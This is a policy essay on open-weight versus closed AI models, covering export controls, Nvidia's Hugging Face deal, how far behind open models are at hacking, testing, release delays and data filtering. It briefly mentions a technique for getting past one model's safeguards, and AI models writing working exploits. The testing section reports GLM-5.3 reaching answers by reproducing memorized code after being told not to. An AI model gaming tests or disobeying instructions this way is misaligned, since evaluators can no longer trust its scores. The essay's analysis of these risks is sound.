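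Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. It also said that other public models could do the same. The public couldn't judge these claims. Officials had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, though one confirmed its existence to Bloomberg.

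The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, as Digital Policy Alert records. By then the department had authorized release to specific "trusted partners", according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For those 18 days, officials in effect chose who could use one company's best models.

A customer running an open-weight model on its own computers couldn't have lost access this way. For a foreign hospital or ministry, this is a strong argument for open weights. The Stimson Center suggests that the order showed other countries how easily the US government could cut them off, and that some may choose Chinese models instead.

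Companies can withdraw access too, even when users have done nothing to cause it. OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor from November 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company. OpenAI said it couldn't be sure that SpaceX would keep to its contract, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

Open weights give less protection to people who can't run the model themselves. A small clinic that uses an open model through a cloud company can lose its account, although it may be able to find another host. Users of closed models also had alternatives in June, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available.

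Catastrophic-risk advocates can draw the opposite lesson from the June shutdown. A government that believed a model was dangerous got it switched off within hours, which would have been impossible if the weights had been public. The evidence may have been too weak to justify the order, but it could be stronger next time. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block models, but objected that this order didn't follow a transparent process set out in law. People's opinion of this power depends on how much they trust whoever holds it, since it cut off harmless users but could one day stop an attack.

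### Computing, data and tools

David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued in a 2023 paper that "open" AI can leave the largest companies in control of computing, data and tools. Kapoor and colleagues cite this paper when they concede the point about hardware.

Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, has since restated the argument in *Open Source* (2026). She says open-source software arguably did decentralize power, because its licenses let people reuse and modify it. But she thinks the important novelty in modern AI is the concentration of data and computing power, and publishing a model doesn't distribute either. The companies that have the data and computing power also have the customers, the economies of scale and the ability to set technical standards.

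She sees some use in open models. Signal uses a small one to find faces in photographs, without uploading them, so that people can blur the faces before posting. She objects that supporters present such modest benefits as a solution to the industry's concentration, which distracts people from finding a real one. West takes a similar view of the industry. In a 2025 report she co-wrote, the AI Now Institute repeated that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech".

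This argument is convincing about hardware and training new models, but less so about other kinds of power. A company benefits when five hosts compete for its business, even if it owns no data center. A country can keep using a model that the US government would like to cut off access to, without training its own. Whittaker and Kapoor's group seem to disagree less about what open weights can do than about how much that matters while a few companies still own the infrastructure.

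Open weights might even strengthen Nvidia, which has more than half the market for the chips that run AI data centers. Some of its largest customers, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, are designing their own chips to depend on it less, so Nvidia needs other buyers. According to Fortune (2026), this is one reason open-weight models matter so much to Nvidia's future.

Publishing a model does little to remove the obstacles facing customers who want to leave Nvidia. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, says American officials were concerned that the company made it harder to switch suppliers and penalized buyers who didn't use its chips exclusively. The French competition authority was worried about the industry's dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. These concerns are not proven offenses, and Kirkwood says most of the investigations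 have stalled.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed on September 3, 2026, to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. The price is roughly 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of about $150 million, so Nvidia is presumably paying more for the site's position in the industry than for its current sales.

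A year earlier, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it didn't want a single dominant investor, according to Fortune (2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, now says the sale to Nvidia will spread power rather than concentrate it, because closed services hold most of the power today and Nvidia's support will give those services some competition (Fierce Network, *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*).

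Delangue may be right about the market for models, but a deal that weakens OpenAI's position there could also strengthen Nvidia's position in chips. Other chip companies use Hugging Face to test their hardware and get it working well with popular models. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to every model builder, and says nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it. Critics say that even if Nvidia keeps this promise, it could make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware.

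The Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry doesn't imply wrongdoing and may not lead to any action. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

Nvidia couldn't take back the models people have already downloaded, and somebody could set up a rival site with copies of many of them, but moving 18 million people to it would be much harder. Most developers look for models where everyone else publishes them, so whoever runs that site has some influence over which models and chips they try first, even when the weights are public.

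### What Chinese companies gain

Axios says China dominates the open-weight category. When a European company replaces Claude with a Chinese model, an American company loses power, but the European company doesn't necessarily gain all of it.

Krikorian thinks China is deliberately using open models to spread its technology around the world, while the United States relies on control to protect its lead. A Chinese developer that gives away its weights can't charge everyone who uses them or switch the model off. But it chooses how the model behaves by default, and people who build products on one version have a reason to adopt the next.

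A bank that adopts Kimi K3 can end up depending on a Chinese developer for the next model and on Nvidia for the chips. The developer has less influence than a closed provider would, because users can keep the old version or modify it. That influence could still matter a lot to a government that wants other countries to build on its companies' work.

### Why some people still want few holders

Like reliability critics, Amodei fears concentrated power. His main worry is an authoritarian government with superior AI, and in the post that Anthropic published in July, he says this danger doesn't depend on whether a model's weights are public. The most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services.

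If so, publishing American weights wouldn't prevent it and might not help much against it. The ban he wants on chip sales to China would reduce one state's power by giving Washington more control over who gets advanced computing. Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic sells its models to the American government, so Anthropic's real argument is that the wrong state might have the technology. The firm says this may be sound policy for the United States but isn't an argument about safety. The June order gives foreigners in particular a reason to take the objection seriously.

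The case for having few holders is stronger for weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organization with a dangerous model independently has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster, through malice or carelessness. With five such organizations, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 0.5%. With 5,000, it is 1 − 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or more than 99%.

But if the danger is that one holder will use its model to control everyone else, rivals with similar models offer protection. Five holders are then safer than one, and 5,000 may be safer still. Both arguments can be correct about the same model, because one reckless holder is enough to release a virus, whereas a company or government is more likely to seize power when nobody can resist it.

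People therefore have a reason to want few holders if they worry most about pandemics, but many if they worry most about tyranny. Konwinski takes both dangers seriously. He rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons, a public-interest institution where scientists from many organizations could work on advanced models without joining a private lab. He admits that it wouldn't match the largest labs' budgets. He doesn't explain what the commons should do with a model that is too dangerous to publish, which is the case where the two camps disagree.

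The Stimson Center accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right. It worries more about the precedent, because officials could use the same measures against companies they dislike, and a less scrupulous company could use safety as an excuse to decide who gets its technology.

### Whether testing rules would protect the largest companies

Safety rules could also concentrate power without directly restricting access. Suppose developers had to spend $5 million testing each new model. Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, so it would spend less than 0.01% of that on testing one model. A startup with $20 million in annual revenue would have to spend a quarter of it.

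Critics call this regulatory capture, where an industry's leading companies get rules that suit them. David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans get their driver's licenses. Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive with very few companies in it. Only a handful of companies make large passenger jets, and Amodei has used aviation as a model.

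Amodei's answer is to exempt less capable models. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure, but doesn't think AI labs should set the threshold on their own. They would have a conflict of interest, much as they do when they choose their own auditors. They could burden smaller competitors by setting the threshold low, or exempt their own models by setting it high.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, an exemption based on capability wouldn't cover a 30-person company that built an open model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. The startup most able to challenge the large labs would therefore face the full cost. The revenue and research-spending limits in the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would probably exempt the startup, but a dangerous model would then go untested.

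A government could avoid this choice by paying for the tests, perhaps with a levy on the largest developers. It could also set a deadline for results, because a startup may run out of money waiting for them. Small developers would then have much less reason to complain about the cost, and everyone with a sufficiently dangerous model would face the same test.

They could still object to the result. If testers judged open models with their safeguards removed, the strongest models might pass only if their developers kept the weights private. Large companies would then gain even if the tests were free and the testers fair. A catastrophic-risk advocate could accept that for the sake of safety, but would need some other way to limit those companies' power, such as requiring them to give customers notice and a right of appeal before cutting off their access.

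## Whether release limits can work when other developers publish

Even if the United States required every American developer to test its models and hold back the dangerous ones, Z.ai and Moonshot could still publish theirs from China. The effect of such a rule depends largely on the capability lag, which is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. If the lag is four months, defenders who see a new ability in a closed model have about four months to prepare before open-weight models have it too.

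### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the organization's own estimates, which range from three months to seven. Two government institutes have made estimates as well.

| Tester and date | Open-weight models | Kind of ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best ones, on average | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best ones since January, on average | General | 4 months |
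| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers measure different things. Epoch AI's figure for May comes from an index that combines many tests into one score. The best open models trailed by 8 points on average, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

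AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested only hacking. It gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also put it in a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. So "four to seven months" combines two results for the same model, and the longer lag comes from the test that more closely resembles a real attack. AISI considers the longer lag weaker evidence because AISI has fewer tests of this kind.

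The two estimates for GLM-5.3 are harder to reconcile, since both are about hacking and they came out a month apart. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the model level with the best closed models of roughly January or February, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. But in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so defenders' head start on Mythos lasted just under five months by Anthropic's tests, while by Barry's estimate it had not yet ended in October.

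Mythos Preview is part of the difficulty because it was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Some people leave it out because the public couldn't use it. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi thought one could argue for a lag of four to seven months if one ignored Mythos-class models and counted from public release dates.

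A lag measures how long ago a closed model reached the score that an open model has now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that score. By then the best closed model scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't predict when an open model will match it. AISI gives a similar warning about the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

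It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI's figure is now smaller than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general figure grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that private testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose poor service may make the models look worse than they are.

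The short estimates matter most for planning defenses. A hospital that expects to have seven months but gets four won't be ready, which is worse than having hurried unnecessarily. Price matters too, because an ability can get much cheaper when an open model acquires it. AISI's long test cost about $85 to run with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

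### What defenders can do in four months

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Before Mythos, Anthropic and Mozilla had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of them serious, and Mozilla had sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of people. A short release delay suits browsers very well because they update themselves.

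But Mozilla's big cleanup in April didn't stop GLM-5.3 from using newer fixes to attack Firefox in September and October. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes and got eight working exploits. It got eight more from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. A head start is therefore much less useful to people who are slow to install fixes. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn thinks that AI can now find and repair flaws quickly enough, and that the remaining difficulty is getting the repairs onto people's machines.

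Equipment that few people think of as computers is the hardest to protect. An industry source quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap hacking models to do the most damage to systems such as old security cameras, door controls and building ventilation, because owners often don't know what they have and seldom update it.

Suppose somebody finds a flaw on the first day of a delay, and that each month companies repair 30% of the servers that still have it, while hospitals repair 3% of the medical devices that still have it.

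| Length of delay | Servers still vulnerable | Medical devices still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 84% | 98% |
| 4 months | 24% | 89% |
| 7 months | 8% | 81% |

At that rate the hospitals would need almost four years to match what the companies did in four months. No plausible capability lag is that long, so a delay alone can't protect the devices. Hospitals would have to replace them, disconnect them from the internet or find money to repair them faster.

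Four months might also be enough to prepare some biological defenses but not others. It is far too short for vaccines if Operation Warp Speed is the best case, as Amodei says. A DNA supplier that already has screening software might be able to start checking every order in that time, but a government would probably need longer to make all suppliers do so.

A head start also helps only the people who get access. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access to Mythos Preview while the White House was still negotiating over it, but CISA, which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure, did not. In June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models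 were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Infighting in Washington was slowing preparations, so some of the time Anthropic gained by holding Mythos back was wasted.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor accept a delay but not lasting control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a short delay could help defenders, but in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they estimate that nonproliferation can provide a delay of a few months at most. They conclude that it is urgent to use those months to build resilience. They reject lasting control because they expect it to require more and more restrictions.

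Catastrophic-risk advocates could answer that developers need only hold back each new model for four months before publishing it, so that defenders always have four months' notice. This would be better than no notice, but the work would never end, because every stronger model would find flaws that the last one had missed. It would also require a permanent authority to decide which models to delay.

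### Whether it matters that others will publish anyway

If an American company wants to publish an open-weight model in March and a Chinese company will publish an equally capable one in June, blocking the American model delays public access to that level of capability by three months. If the Chinese model is already public, blocking the American one does almost nothing except deny attackers a second model with different strengths.

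The best open-weight models are currently Chinese, so limits on most American open-weight models would achieve little. The argument that others will publish anyway is much weaker for the best closed models. Open-weight models lag behind them because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their weights. If OpenAI released the weights of GPT-6 Astra tomorrow, defenders would lose whatever time they had left before open-weight models caught up with it.

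This is why the same fact can support both camps. A reliability critic can cite it against a proposal to stop a startup from publishing a model weaker than GLM-5.3. A catastrophic-risk advocate can accept that argument and still want OpenAI to keep Astra's weights private. They only have to disagree about releasing an open-weight model more capable than any that people can already download.

### The limits of one country's rules

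China's government is better placed than any other to stop the leading open-weight releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that it could stop them, by law or other means. He infers that officials didn't see an unacceptable risk in releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some people took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster points out that Xi's next point was the need for security and control, and that Xi closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance these aims.

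China currently benefits from open releases. They spread its technology and attract investors and talent to its startups, which don't have enough chips to serve every user themselves. Webster doubts that China would end these releases for fear of dissidents, since the government already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks hacking is a more likely reason, if AI models start to threaten Chinese interests. Chinese hospitals have vulnerable computers too, so the United States might achieve more by discussing that risk with Beijing than by banning Chinese models at home.

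The US government could also try to slow Chinese developers. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 said that models made by copying closed ones don't match the full performance of the originals and only appear comparable on some tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, preventing it could lengthen their lag, but neither document shows by how much. Narayanan and Kapoor think chip export controls do far more to preserve a country's lead than to stop abilities from spreading.

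Governments could also require companies that rent out computers to refuse customers who remove a model's safeguards, since the strongest open-weight models need hardware worth millions of dollars. That would work for a while against people without their own machines. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year or less, so people would eventually be able to run a model with any particular ability on their own computers. A host in another country could also ignore the rule.

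After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the version that passed applied only to people who knew their instructions were helping someone commit a crime. A similar law for AI could apply to someone who sells a stripped-down model to an extortion gang, but it wouldn't apply to a developer that publishes weights for everyone.

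### What the law requires now

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, even if the developer is elsewhere. Developers must keep technical documentation, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Those that publish weights under a free and open-source license are excused from most of the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

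That exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The EU presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act doesn't ban anyone from publishing weights.

A threshold based on the amount of computing used in training can miss capable open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, both below the EU threshold. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it. EU officials can designate a model below the threshold as risky, but they would first have to notice it, and by then the weights might be public.

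China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires the state to give development and security equal emphasis. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China, and providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment. Most of the regulation probably doesn't apply to a company that only publishes weights for other people to run. But a Chinese company would also have to consider what officials might do even without a specific rule.

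No general federal rule in the United States requires developers to get approval before publishing weights. Anthropic and Senate negotiators have discussed powers to block a model, but these are still proposals. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of both open and closed models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

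Semafor, citing Reuters, reported that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI frameworks. The plans could change or be dropped, and they would put pressure on governments rather than create a duty for developers.

### Testing open and closed models alike

Both camps might accept compulsory testing of all models above a certain level of ability. Kimi K3 provides some evidence that this is practical for open-weight models. In July, CAISI and AISI tested its hacking ability after Moonshot had launched it as an online service but before the company was due to publish the weights. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and beat GLM-5.2. Testers can therefore examine an open-weight model before its weights are published, which is irreversible, although in this case they had no power to stop publication.

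The main objection is that a test may wrongly pass or fail a model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular found the model reached correct answers by repeatedly reproducing code from memory after being told not to. Reliability critics have long warned that memorized answers inflate scores, and here inflated scores could make a model look too dangerous to publish. Tests can also underestimate a model, because an attacker would try to get the best possible performance out of it and testers may not. AISI says it didn't try to do this with open-weight models, and so probably underestimated them slightly.

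Testers could reduce both errors by writing new tasks for each assessment and examining how the model reached its answers. That takes more time and expertise than running a standard test, and small developers would have to wait for the results.

### Delaying publication

Z.ai has shown that an open-weight developer can accept a delay without a law requiring it. It spent the two-week delay testing GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the company also published a record of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. Anthropic and OpenAI chose a longer-lasting restriction and still require organizations to register to use their best hacking models.

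Two weeks is very short, enough to repair only 16% of the servers in the invented example. A longer delay would help more, but a developer that waits four months may lose its customers to a rival that publishes first. The delay could instead depend on progress, with the developer publishing once the most widely used programs have been repaired. That rule would also need a final date, because otherwise the owner of a neglected program could hold up everybody else.

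Reliability critics lose little from such a delay, because researchers still eventually get a permanent copy. Catastrophic-risk advocates may accept a delay with an end date for a model that could help with hacking, because most of the repairs can be finished by then, but not for a model that could help start a pandemic while there is still no vaccine.

### Paying for resilience

Funding for resilience is the only proposal here that doesn't depend on what Chinese developers do. Kapoor and Narayanan want bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) to cover much more than technology companies' products. Mozilla's April repairs show how much defenders can do when they have a good model and people to act on its findings.

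Almost everybody agrees with this, but it hasn't attracted much money. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a letter in which members of Congress asked the government to coordinate better on cyber risks, but note that so far there is only the letter. It is also easier to fund finding flaws than repairing them. A government that wanted to use the capability lag well would probably spend more on technicians for small hospitals than on another search for bugs.

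Resilience offers less protection against loss of control. Better-defended computers would make it harder for an AI system to spread, but people who expect AI systems to become far more capable than humans won't want to rely on those defenses.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer can also try to make a model that is safer even after people remove its safeguards. To do this, the developer removes the relevant texts on biological weapons from the training data, so the model never learns the answers to questions it would otherwise be trained to refuse.

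In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and their colleagues filtered documents about dangerous biology out of training data. They used a list of technical terms to flag documents, then had another model decide which of those to remove. The 6.9-billion-parameter models they trained on the remaining text knew much less about dangerous biology than models trained on unfiltered data, but did about as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of relevant text. This worked far less well on the filtered models than on models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training. Filtering increased the computing required by less than 1%.

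The most serious weakness is that a filtered model can still use information it is given, such as a scientific paper that an attacker pastes in or results from a connected search engine. The models tested were also small, so the result may not hold for one that can infer the filtered facts. Biologists doing legitimate research would also lose some help.

Filtering training data would probably do less to prevent hacking. The knowledge needed to attack a program is mostly the knowledge needed to write and repair one, so a developer can't remove it without making the model bad at programming. eWeek reports that Z.ai said some of GLM-5.3's security skills emerged late in training. Such skills would also be hard to prevent by filtering the texts a model is trained on first.

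Still, filtering biology out of training data requires little compromise from either camp. Developers could keep publishing weights, and an attacker who downloaded them would get less help. Outsiders would have trouble checking a company's claim that it had filtered its data unless the company published the remaining texts. Reliability critics have for years wanted developers to publish their training data, and filtering would give catastrophic-risk advocates a reason to want this too.
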